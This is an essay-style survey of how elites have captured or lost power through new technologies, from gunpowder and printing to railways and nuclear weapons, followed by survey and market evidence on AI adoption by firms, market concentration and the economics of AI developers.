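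The advantage lasted only a few generations. In the early 1500s Italian engineers began to build low, thick walls with projecting bastions, and a siege could again take many months. The historian Geoffrey Parker argues that these fortresses forced rulers to raise much larger armies and therefore build stronger states. Jeremy Black instead places more of the change after 1660, and thinks rulers could afford large armies because they had already come to terms with their nobles. If Black is right, monarchs had gathered power before the new armies appeared.

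The new walls also protected rebels. Dutch towns, many of them run by merchants, held out behind them against the Spanish monarchy, which recognised the Dutch Republic in 1648.

Some elites rejected firearms and lost power. The Mamluks, a caste of cavalrymen, ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517 with infantry who carried guns. In his classic account, David Ayalon argues that the Mamluks used cannon in sieges but left handguns to low-status troops, because their rank depended on horsemanship, which would have been worthless if they fought on foot with guns. Later historians, including Robert Irwin, think Ayalon exaggerated this resistance.

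### Printing in Europe and the Ottoman Empire

The Catholic Church was one of the first large customers for printing, and ordered thousands of indulgences, certificates that reduced the penalty for sins. After 1517 Martin Luther's supporters also used printing, to attack indulgences and the pope. The Church responded with lists of forbidden books but still lost much of northern Europe. Many of the winners were already powerful, such as the Protestant kings and princes who took over Church land. Rulers also tried to control printing. In 1557 the English crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, a near-monopoly and the right to search for illegal presses.

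Historians disagree about how much the printing press itself contributed to the Reformation and modern science. Elizabeth Eisenstein treated it as a major cause of both because it spread identical texts widely. Adrian Johns replied that early printed books were often unreliable, and that printers and readers had to build trust in them over generations.

In the Ottoman Empire, Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Hebrew by the 1490s, but the first Ottoman Turkish press received its licence only in 1727, and the licence excluded religious works. The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin contrast this delay with the empire's quick adoption of guns, which strengthened the sultan. On their account, the sultan blocked printing to protect his own position, because printing threatened the religious scholars, who controlled much of the empire's learning and whose approval made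 his rule legitimate.

Ottoman rulers may not have blocked the printing press. The historian Kathryn Schwartz found no Ottoman decree to support the claim, repeated in many books, that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, and she traced the story to European writers. Readers may have preferred manuscripts, which skilled copyists supplied in large numbers. In terms of the inequality *B* + *R* > *C*, the press may have offered too little benefit to be worth adopting, even without a ban. The dynasty stayed in power until 1922, so the delay in adopting the press did not quickly end its rule.

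### Railways and industry

The best-documented attempts to block a technology come from the nineteenth century. Acemoglu and Robinson use them to illustrate their theory that rulers resist technologies which threaten their hold on power.

| Country | Early attitude of those in power | What changed it | Who held power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Landowners let industry grow | Little needed to change | Landowners, who gave up power gradually through voting reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884 |
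| Prussia, later Germany | Landowners opposed factories in the east, and officials distrusted railways | The 1848 revolutions and an alliance with industrialists | The same landowners, with industrialists as partners, until 1918 |
| Austria | Emperor Francis I refused a steam railway | His death in 1835 and the 1848 revolution | The Habsburg dynasty, until 1918 |
| Russia | Ministers feared that railways would spread unrest | Defeat in the Crimean War | The tsars, until 1917 |
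| Japan | The shogun's government restricted foreign trade | The arrival of an American fleet in 1853 | A new oligarchy, which replaced the shogun in 1868 |

Some rulers stated their fears openly. Francis rejected the railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russia's finance minister complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel". Such fears had some basis, because Russia's later industrialisation brought a wave of strikes in 1902 and 1903 and then the revolution of 1905.

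Russia was less uniformly hostile to railways than Acemoglu and Robinson suggest. They count only one line in the reign of Nicholas I, from 1825 to 1855, but a short line opened in 1837 and another, between St Petersburg and Moscow, opened in 1851. Nicholas had ordered the second line over the objections of several ministers. Acemoglu and Robinson also attribute Austria's slow growth mainly to the state, but the economic historian John Komlos found that the major reforms around 1850 made little difference to growth.

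Foreign rivalry clearly mattered in Russia and Japan, where policy changed soon after a defeat or a threat. It explains less in Britain, where landowners had diversified their wealth and could profit from industry, or in Austria, where the turning point was a revolution at home.

Rivalry can also push a ruler into a reform that other elites will not accept. The Ottoman sultan Selim III began to build a modern army in the 1790s, largely because he feared Russia. The janissaries, the old infantry corps, saw the new troops as a threat. In 1807 they and other opponents deposed him with the approval of the chief religious authority. A later sultan, Mahmud II, could build a new army only after he destroyed the janissaries in 1826.

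### Which innovations favour leading powers

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such differences among militaries with adoption-capacity theory, which he developed in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. According to the theory, a military's ability to adopt an innovation depends on whether it can pay for it and reorganise to use it. Established militaries usually have more money, but they also have more to reorganise, including the careers of officers who mastered the old way of fighting.

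| Innovation | Cost | Reorganisation needed | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Leading powers |
| Aircraft carriers as mobile airfields | High | High | Very few navies, above all the American |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High for established groups | Newer groups, such as al-Qaeda |

Costly innovations that need little reorganisation favour leading powers, while cheap ones that need a lot of it favour newcomers. For example, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA had long experience of other methods and did not adopt suicide bombing. Chavez mentions a rival explanation, that groups avoid tactics their supporters would condemn. Horowitz accepts that this matters but thinks organisation explains more of the groups' choices.

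An expensive innovation can still help a challenger if it makes the leader's old equipment obsolete. The British battleship *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, outclassed every older battleship, most of which were British. This left Germany with a smaller gap to close between its fleet and Britain's.

Like Dafoe's theory of selection, this theory is circular without independent evidence. Researchers could measure an organisation's flexibility beforehand, for instance by its age and research spending.

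#### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of powerful states capturing the gains from a new technology. The United States built the first ones because it feared that Germany would build them, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then allowed these five to keep their weapons while other members promised not to build any. Many countries that could have afforded a bomb relied on an American alliance instead.

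The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that states have built nuclear weapons not only out of rivalry but also for prestige, or because scientists and officials at home lobbied for them. France's programme, for example, owed much to its wish to remain a great power.

The first five nuclear powers could not keep the weapons to themselves. Knowledge spread, costs fell, and governments could pay for a program over many years, so even North Korea eventually built a bomb. The weapons also did not keep every elite that had them in power. The Soviet Communist Party lost power in 1991, when the country still had tens of thousands of warheads. Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but they are little use against a failing economy or citizens who want a different government.

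#### A weapon that states gave up

Leading powers may prefer to ban a weapon that would help weaker rivals. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The biologist Matthew Meselson had advised the White House that the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, would gain nothing by showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) credits this early norm with discouraging states from seeking military leadership in biotechnology for decades.

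That is true of the United States but not of the Soviet Union, which signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, as President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The convention required no routine inspections that might have caught the violation. The American decision still made sense because nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack whether or not the Soviets complied. A state would find it harder to give up a technology that had no such substitute.

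#### Horowitz's two scenarios for AI

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies the theory to AI and describes two scenarios. In one, militaries mostly adapt commercial AI. The gap between strong and weak militaries narrows because companies in many countries have reason to copy commercial AI, and a trained model needs far less computing power to run than it took to train. If militaries all have systems of similar quality, they may compete on numbers again, for example with swarms of cheap drones.

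In the other scenario, the most valuable systems have no civilian equivalent. An example might be software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Rivals would struggle to copy such systems, especially if training them took enormous computing power, so the advantage would stay with countries such as the United States, China and Russia.

A leading military could waste its advantage by refusing to reorganise. Drone swarms that replaced piloted aircraft would threaten pilots' careers, which Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, did not. Horowitz notes that the US Navy chose a drone that refuels piloted aircraft over an advanced armed one.

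The Pentagon's use of commercial models on GenAI.mil fits the first scenario, at least for office work. It is weak evidence about battle management, where militaries have more reason to build their own systems and keep them secret.

### Electricity and the advantage of a broad industrial base

Horowitz expects commercial technology to spread quickly and narrow military gaps. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, argue that a general-purpose technology can instead spread slowly and widen them. Buying a generator is easy, but electrifying an army takes engineers, suppliers and repair workshops, most of them in the civilian economy.

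Over several decades, electricity changed armed forces through searchlights, telephones, radio and the aiming of naval guns, and it made arms factories more productive. It did not produce the death rays that forecasters in the 1890s expected. The US Navy could have begun to use radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers thought it would reduce their authority aboard ship. The US Army also struggled to keep electricians, whom it paid about $40 a month when private firms offered about $100.

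Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored electrical research and trained specialists, and its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and it depended on imports that stopped when the First World War began. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted Russian marching orders and captured about 100,000 men.

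Russia's general backwardness might explain this failure just as well as its weak electrical industry does. Ding and Dafoe therefore also look at submarines, which required a much narrower set of skills. In the Baltic, Russia's Bars-class submarines sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 in total. Russia was thus closer to Britain in submarines than in electrification, which supports the argument, although sinkings also depend on how many boats there were and where they patrolled. Comparing Britain with Germany would be a harder test, because Germany was the challenger and had the larger electrical industry. If Germany gained more from electricity than Britain did, the theory would hold, but the technology would have helped the challenger.

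#### Diffusion and national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. The usual view, which a review for the IMF (2024) traces to historians such as Paul Kennedy, is that a country rises by dominating the most important new industries.

- **Britain, First Industrial Revolution.** In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributes Britain's lead to the gradual spread of machinery through many trades, not to cotton. Mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, helped to supply the skills.
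- **The United States, Second Industrial Revolution.** Germany had the more celebrated chemists, but American industry made wider use of machine tools and interchangeable parts.
- **The United States and Japan, late twentieth century.** Japanese firms led in consumer electronics, but computers spread further through the American economy, and Japan never overtook it.

The skills of ordinary engineers, rather than those of star scientists, therefore matter most. Ding thinks this favours the United States over China in AI.

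Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, accept much of this but raise several objections. Daniel Drezner points out that general-purpose technologies are easier to recognise afterwards than in advance, and that Ding's book contains little about political choices. Ding replies that patent data can help to identify such technologies early. David Kang explains Japan's failure to overtake the United States more simply, by its much smaller population. China has about four times the American population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that great powers need efficiency as well as size. He adds that Japan's economy reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65 percent. These figures show that Japan was a serious challenger, but they do not refute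 Kang's point that China has more room to grow.

#### Whether AI will take as long

Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear. AI may well spread faster, because electricity needed power stations, cables and rebuilt factories, whereas a language model runs on computers that offices already have. The Pentagon's user count, for instance, grew quickly. But user counts measure access better than they measure reorganisation, which is the main subject of the comparison with electricity.

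A more serious objection is that AI may do some of the reorganising itself. In the discussion of Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and drives its own spread. If AI can write the software that fits it to each office and factory, a shortage of engineers will delay its adoption less than a similar shortage delayed the adoption of electricity in Russia. A country with few engineers could then catch up quickly if it could get the models and computers.

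Inventors may also gain more from AI than they did from electricity, because owning the best generator did little to help a company design the next one. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, the inventor could pull ahead before diffusion has much effect. None of the historical cases closely resembles this scenario, so they are weak evidence against it.

### Aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography

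States no longer make most important technologies themselves, so companies may now be the elite that captures them. Jade Leung studied this in a thesis that GovAI, an AI governance research centre, summarises in *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*. The thesis compares the roles of the state, firms and researchers in the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography.

In all three cases, the state paid for much of the early research, and firms later took over most of the spending. The state then depended on the firms' products but also worried that rivals would buy them, so it imposed export controls on satellites, biological materials and encryption software.

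The balance of power between companies and governments differed by technology. Aerospace companies stayed close to the government because it was their most important customer. Biotechnology companies had many other customers and more freedom. In cryptography, the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its earlier dominance. Academics published strong codes in the 1970s, companies sold them, and the agency tried to stop their spread with secrecy orders on patents and pressure for weaker standards. By about 2000, firms had won much looser export rules. Yet some companies quietly cooperated with the agency. Reuters reported that the security company RSA accepted $10 million to make a weak NSA-backed component the default in one of its products.

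From these patterns, Leung made several predictions about AI in 2019:

- The state would put more legal limits on AI companies and press them harder to serve national security.
- It would use export controls, which would work poorly on software.
- Some companies would face protests over military work, but others would sell to the state with little friction.
- Researchers would lose political influence, despite their recent successes.

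The last prediction was surprising because Google had decided not to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018, when more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work. Two developments fit the predictions, however. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil by December 2025, and the United States has restricted exports of AI chips, which are easier to stop at a border than software.

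Three American cases are limited evidence for a general pattern, and the model did not fit all of them. Leung had expected firms to face a public backlash for selling to the state, but this happened only in cryptography. Still, the cases suggest that a state can lose its technical lead to companies and keep its power over them, because it still writes the laws and signs large contracts.

### Elites, newcomers and workers

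In *Power and Progress*, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology benefits those who already have power unless others force them to share the gains. Their main example when they discuss the book with Viswanath, in *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, is the British Industrial Revolution. New machines spread from the 1720s, but Johnson says working people waited some 120 years for better conditions. Many machines replaced workers, trade unions were illegal for part of the period, and few men could vote.

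Economic historians still dispute how badly workers did. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson found that real wages rose strongly after about 1820. Charles Feinstein later estimated that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. His estimate is closer to the book's account.

Even on that account, the people who grew rich often came from outside the old elite. Acemoglu describes them as a new class of ambitious people who wanted to rise in British society. They became factory owners while the landowners still controlled Parliament. Dutch merchants and Japan's new rulers also gained at the expense of more established powers. These cases contradict the claim that existing elites capture every powerful technology, but they fit the book's more important point that a small group can take most of the gains, leaving little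 for workers whose wages stagnate.

The book's evidence for a better outcome comes from the United States after the Second World War, where unions accepted new machines but insisted that employers train workers to use them. Wages rose along with productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson expect the gains from AI to be less widely shared because unions are now much weaker. Their explanation is plausible, but fast growth and more schooling, among many other factors, also raised wages in those decades.

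### How famous cases mislead

Historians remember a technology that toppled a dynasty better than one a government adopted without incident. Suppose existing elites kept power after 80 of 100 important technologies and lost it after the other 20. If historians wrote about all 20 falls but only one in ten of the uneventful cases, elites would have fallen in 20 of the 28 recorded cases, or 71 percent, compared with 20 percent of all cases.

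A bias in the historical record also makes blocking a technology look more futile than it is. Francis I's refusal of a railway is famous because other countries built railways and Austria later followed. If a ruler suppressed an invention that nobody else developed, there may be no record of it.

Who counts as a winner also depends on the end date chosen. Britain's landowners look like winners if the account ends in 1850 and losers if it ends in 1950. Russia's tsars blocked industry, then adopted it, and fell about 60 years later, so a writer can cite them as a warning against either policy.

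Cases where a theory's predicted result did not happen help to correct these biases. Wei and Solingen praise Ding for including Japan, which led in several new industries but did not overtake the United States. A stronger test would start with a complete list of technologies, such as the 20 that Comin and Hobijn used to study lobbies, and record who held power in each country before each technology arrived and 50 years later.

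## Business surveys and market data: why firms adopt and which firms gain

Historians mostly write about technologies that upset people. Statistical agencies also survey the many ordinary firms that have no use for a new technology, so their figures give a fairer picture of how far AI has spread. The figures are less useful for explaining why firms adopt it.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks. In the survey period ending November 1, 2026, 25.0 percent of businesses with employees had used AI, up from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025. These figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the bureau's data kept by the consultant Kent Applied.

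Large firms are ahead in AI adoption, though by less than one might expect. The averages in the next table come from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) and cover the bureau's six surveys up to October 4, 2026.

| Employees | Firms that had used AI in the last two weeks |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
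| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms use AI slightly more than firms with 5 to 19 employees. One likely reason is age. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) notes that young firms are active AI users and are more likely to be small.

Differences between industries are about as wide. In early May 2026, the national adoption rate was about 20 percent, but the rate was 39.7 percent in the information sector, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance and around 14 percent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Size and industry also reinforce each other. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the bureau, found rates of 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

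All these figures depend on how the bureau words its question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services"; after that, it asked about use in "any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. By Allen's figures, the new wording raised the reported rate in manufacturing from about 5 to 12 percent, and in professional services from about 23 to 33 percent.

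The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The new name made little difference to the national rate, which was 24.6 percent in the last survey before the change and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two.

European agencies ask firms whether they use any of several listed technologies and leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, so their figures are not comparable with the American ones. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20 percent of firms used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021, as reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Ireland's national statistics office, the CSO, found that 57.7 percent of large firms and 17.2 percent of small ones used AI. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used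 artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Finnish firms using AI rose by 17 percentage points in a year, and that 83 percent of firms with at least 100 employees used it.

The European figures show that 42 percent of Danish firms used AI in 2025 but only 5.2 percent of Romanian ones. Yet firms in both countries sell in the same single market, and many face the same competitors. Wages, skills and the mix of industries differ far more between the two countries than foreign competition does, so they probably explain most of the gap. This is only rough evidence about how rivalry affects adoption, because businesses such as hairdressers and builders compete with local firms, not firms abroad.

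### Why other surveys give much higher totals

Adoption estimates in surveys from late 2025 and 2026 range from 18 to nearly 90 percent. The surveys count different things, and two cover other countries as well as the United States.

Allen compares the Census figures with two other surveys. In the Real-Time Population Survey, workers report their own use of generative AI. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, executives answer for their firms. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Ramp, which handles business spending, counts how many of its customers pay an AI supplier in a given month. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) presents Ramp's figure alongside a poll by the consulting firm McKinsey in 97 countries.

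| Measure | What counts as adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | The firm used AI in any function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | The same | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | A worker uses generative AI for work | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | An executive says the firm has adopted AI | 78%, weighted by employment |
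| Yotzov and colleagues | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% of firms |
| Ramp, September 2026 | The firm paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% of customers |
| McKinsey, May and June 2026 | A respondent reports regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% of respondents |

Some of the difference comes from whether firms are weighted equally or by number of workers. Suppose 99 percent of firms are small, employ 40 percent of all workers and have an adoption rate of 20 percent. The other 1 percent are large, employ 60 percent of workers and have an adoption rate of 80 percent. About 21 percent of firms then use AI, but 56 percent of workers are at a firm that does.

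Allen thinks that differences of this kind explain much of the gap between the Census figure and the executives' 78 percent. Their role is probably smaller, because the Census Bureau's own weighting by employment raises its rate from 18 to 32 percent, which closes only 14 of the 60 points. Most of the rest must come from who answers and what they count as use. Allen mentions that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, and that firms may still take the Census question to mean substantial use.

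McKinsey's question about regular use gave the highest figure of any survey, but 36 percent of its respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Within a single survey, fewer respondents report regular use than any use. In the workers' survey, 41 percent used generative AI at work, 35 percent had used it in the previous week and 12 percent every day. More than two-thirds of the executives in the four-country survey used AI regularly, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week. Among the American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions. An October 2026 survey for the European Commission found that 42 percent of small and medium-sized firms used AI or software that helps to manage staff, but most of these users called their use limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools,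 but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

Ramp's data record payments, so they avoid the problem of flattering answers. But firms can pay for AI without using it, and the unused Copilot seats would have counted as adoption. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. The true American rate of regular use is probably below the Census figure for firms, and well below what executives report.

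### What firms say moved them

Official surveys are more informative about how firms use AI than about why they adopted it. The Census working paper found that the most common uses were sales and marketing (52 percent of users), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Two-thirds of users relied on AI only to help workers, and only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of it. These answers suggest that most firms are trying out a convenient tool.

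Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) found in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that the reason firms most often gave for not using AI was that it did not apply to their business. A manager who was very afraid of competitors would be unlikely to give that answer. However, the survey dates from 2023 and 2024, when the tools were weaker and fewer competitors had them.

Evidence that firms adopt out of fear comes mostly from commercial polls. In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, for example, 64 percent agreed that the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. IBM sells AI and advice about AI, so it gains if executives worry about falling behind. The survey question also refers only to "some technologies", which may not include AI.

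Even a neutral pollster would have trouble with this question. Executives can easily agree that competition matters, and those whose AI spending has produced little may prefer that explanation. A pollster also can't tell from the answer what the firm would have done without rivals, since *B* alone may exceed *C* in the inequality *B* + *R* > *C*. Asking whether the firm would cancel its AI contracts if its main competitor cancelled first would get closer, although few executives would know.

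Yotzov and colleagues offer better evidence, because they asked about results. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The same executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three. Firms are therefore adopting AI ahead of measurable gains. They might do this because they fear being late, but also because they are following fashion or making a sensible bet that is still small, at 1.5 hours a week of an executive's time.

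### Studies of pressure on firms

A better approach is to compare firms that came under pressure for reasons unrelated to AI with firms that did not. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, whose model of layoffs appeared earlier, cite *Forced to Change?* (Li, Huang and Shi, 2025) as showing that competitive pressure accelerates adoption, but that paper is about a different kind of pressure.

Li and colleagues combined several archives of data on American public companies to study what happened after the press exposed labour problems such as discrimination or unsafe working conditions. Such incidents can damage a firm's reputation (University of Miami, 2025). Exposed firms then invested more in AI, but not in other information technology or anything else. They later employed less labour and had fewer labour problems reported in the press. The effect was stronger in firms with more motive and ability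 to invest, and the automation seemed to be aimed mainly at highly skilled work.

Bad publicity makes it more expensive to rely on workers, whatever competitors do, so it raises *B* and leaves *R* unchanged. The study is therefore evidence for a motive other than rivalry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe it more accurately in their introduction, where they cite it in discussing scrutiny of labour issues. The direction of causation is also somewhat uncertain, because a company that already plans to replace its staff may treat them worse and so attract the press coverage that appears to come first.

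The best-known study that does isolate the effect of rivals is about computers. *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2016), by Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen, followed firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. When China joined the World Trade Organization, Europe had to remove its quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing. The quotas had covered only some products, so some firms suddenly faced many more Chinese competitors while similar firms did not, and neither group had chosen its exposure because of its plans for technology. The exposed firms increased their use of computers and patented more.

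This pattern fits the rivalry explanation, but the effect was modest. Chinese competition accounted for about 14 percent of the improvement in European firms' technology between 2000 and 2007. About half of that came from firms that upgraded, and the other half from workers moving from backward firms to advanced ones. The second half is selection in Dafoe's sense, which can happen without managers fearing competitors. In the United States, David Autor and colleagues found that Chinese competition reduced patenting, perhaps because it left firms with less money for research. Patents measure invention, so this does not contradict the result for computers, but it shows that competition can also make firms cut back.

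A study of French manufacturers suggests that firms have some reason to fear being left behind. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found that 598 of 55,390 firms adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters were large and together accounted for about a fifth of all manufacturing employment. They became more productive and hired more people, but their competitors shrank, and total employment across the industries fell.

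The adoption of robots and office computers is an imperfect guide to the adoption of language models. A robot takes months to install and competitors can see the factory being rebuilt, while a law firm can start using a chatbot in an afternoon and its rivals may never find out. Rivalry also matters less to the decision when adoption is cheap, because *B* alone is more often enough to justify a low *C*.

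### Whether adopters grow

In the standard study of which firms gain from AI, *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues used résumés to measure how many AI specialists each American public company had between 2010 and 2018. Companies whose share of AI staff grew by one standard deviation more than average had roughly 20 percent more sales growth over the eight years. The extra growth came mostly from new products, with little sign of lower costs, and it went mainly to companies that were already large.

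Growth might have caused the hiring, since successful companies can afford more specialists. To check, Babina and colleagues looked at companies that had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research. These companies found AI staff more easily for reasons unrelated to their recent sales, and they also grew faster.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that American firms that used AI in more functions reported better commercial performance. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that productivity was higher where adoption was higher, especially for image recognition and process automation. Small and medium-sized firms lagged in every country in that study. Both results are correlations, and well-run firms would probably perform better and try new software sooner even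 if the software had no effect. Large gains are also hard to reconcile with the nine in ten executives who have seen no effect on productivity.

### A rise in concentration, then perhaps a fall

If large firms adopt first and grow faster as a result, markets should become more concentrated. Babina and colleagues found this for 2010 to 2018. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), an unfinished draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, repeated the analysis with job advertisements instead of résumés and extended it to 2025.

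Concentration is measured by the largest firm's share of its industry's sales and by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. Markups are the ratio of a firm's price to its cost. The table shows how much more each measure rose in industries where the share of AI jobs grew by one additional standard deviation.

| Measure | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
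| Largest firm's share of sales | 8.1 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 30% | 0.6% |
| Average markup | 5% | 4% |

The link with concentration has practically vanished, and the recent estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one. But the data may miss what has changed, because they cover only listed companies and so leave out most small firms that might be gaining or losing ground. Job advertisements are also a weaker sign of adoption than when firms needed specialists to build their own models, since a firm can now subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude without advertising for anyone.

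Other studies disagree in ways that suggest which firms gain depends on the type of AI. Firooz and colleagues cite work by Lu, Phillips and Yang that links AI adoption in China with more concentrated industries. They also cite Adams and colleagues, who found that large firms adopt AI for setting prices more often and that it raises their markups most. Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes found that cheap cloud computing favoured large firms with plenty of data, while the advances behind modern language models helped smaller ones.

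#### How the San Francisco model works

Firooz and colleagues built a model to explain the change. In it, each firm decides whether to pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, for example to retrain staff or secure data. Only firms above a certain size find this worthwhile, so the largest adopt first. When AI becomes cheaper or better, the firms that already use it become more efficient and take more of the market, while some smaller firms start using it and win customers back.

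The balance can shift, as in a hypothetical market where one large firm has a 40 percent share, three medium firms have 12 percent each and six small firms have 4 percent each. AI makes a firm 1.5 times as attractive to customers at first, and twice as attractive later.

| Who uses AI | Large firm's market share |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% |
| The large firm, with early AI | 50% |
| The large firm, with better AI | 57% |
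| The large and medium firms, with better AI | 45% |
| All ten firms | 40% |

In the full model, concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. This holds whether AI spreads because the technology improves or because adoption gets cheaper. It also holds if firms can improve AI with their own data, which might be expected to help the largest firms most. The Census adoption rate was 18 percent when Firooz and colleagues calibrated the model, so they expect further adoption to reduce concentration.

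At the November 2026 adoption rate of 25 percent, the model implies that concentration should already be falling. However, an adopter in the model has paid to reorganise its production, whereas a firm can answer yes to the Census Bureau because one employee used a chatbot. Under the older, narrower question, the rate was just under 10 percent in September 2025, a level at which concentration in the American economy should still have been rising. The model provides no way to determine which question better matches its definition of adoption.

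The turning point may also depend partly on how concentration is measured, which is by the sales share of the top 10 percent of firms. When adoption is rare, the next firm to adopt is usually in that top tenth, so its growth raises the group's share. Once adoption passes 10 percent, new adopters mostly come from outside the group. Concentration still rises and then falls when measured by the share of the top 1 percent, but there is little reason to treat the 15 percent turning point as fixed.

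Markups can rise even when market concentration falls. Suppose AI cuts a firm's cost per item from $10 to $8, and the firm lowers its price from $12 to $11. Customers save a dollar, but the markup rises from 20 to 37.5 percent. In the model, average markups keep rising when falling AI prices drive adoption, and the OECD's index of language-model prices shows that prices are falling. Markups also rose with AI in the data for both periods. Large firms may therefore lose some market share but keep their profits.

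Firooz and colleagues calculate that a subsidy of about 3 percent of AI users' revenue would do the most good, because firms with high markups produce too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead recommend a tax on automation, because they count the sales that firms lose when dismissed workers spend less, which Firooz and colleagues' model leaves out.

The model's predicted fall in concentration depends on small firms being able to buy the same AI as large ones. The OECD warns that developers may reserve their most capable models for some customers, in which case concentration could fall later than predicted or not at all.

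### The firms that build AI

The pressures toward concentration are stronger in the market for AI models than in the markets where firms use the models. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe these pressures in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024).

The most basic advantage of large AI developers is economies of scale. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little. If training costs $1 billion and each customer costs $20 a year to serve, a developer with 10 million customers must earn $120 from each to cover its costs in the first year, while a developer with 100 million needs only $30. One model can also do many kinds of work, so a developer can spread the cost of training across products in law, medicine and programming.

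Korinek and Vipra also worry that the market might tip, meaning a modest lead grows until one company has nearly all the customers. A popular model gives its developer more feedback from users, which helps the developer improve the model and attract more users. A model that speeds up AI research could widen its developer's lead even faster.

Finally, companies may integrate vertically by owning several stages of production. Google designs its own chips, rents out computers, trains Gemini and puts it into its search engine and office software. Microsoft and Amazon have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and also rent computers to them. Integration can lower costs, but a cloud company could give its own models better terms than it gives a competitor's, and a model developer could copy products that other firms build on its model.

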